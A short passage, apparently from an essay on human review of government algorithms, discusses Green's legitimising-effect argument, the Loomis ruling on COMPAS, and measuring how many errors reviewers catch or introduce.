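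The legitimising effect is harder to establish than the failure to catch errors. Researchers would need to show that governments adopt worse algorithms, or that the public accepts them more readily, when the law promises human review. Officials might have used the same systems without any reviewer. But Loomis is one example that fits Green's argument, because the court relied on warnings and the judges' own discretion to prevent misuse of COMPAS.

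Making reviewers personally responsible would not necessarily solve the problem. Accountability made no significant difference when researchers imposed it on airline pilots, and a reviewer who fears blame for overriding a score has a reason to follow it. An agency could instead publish the share of known errors its reviewers catch and the number of correct outputs they wrongly change. If reviewers caught 4 of 20 errors but introduced 6 new ones, the agency would have to explain why it kept the review.
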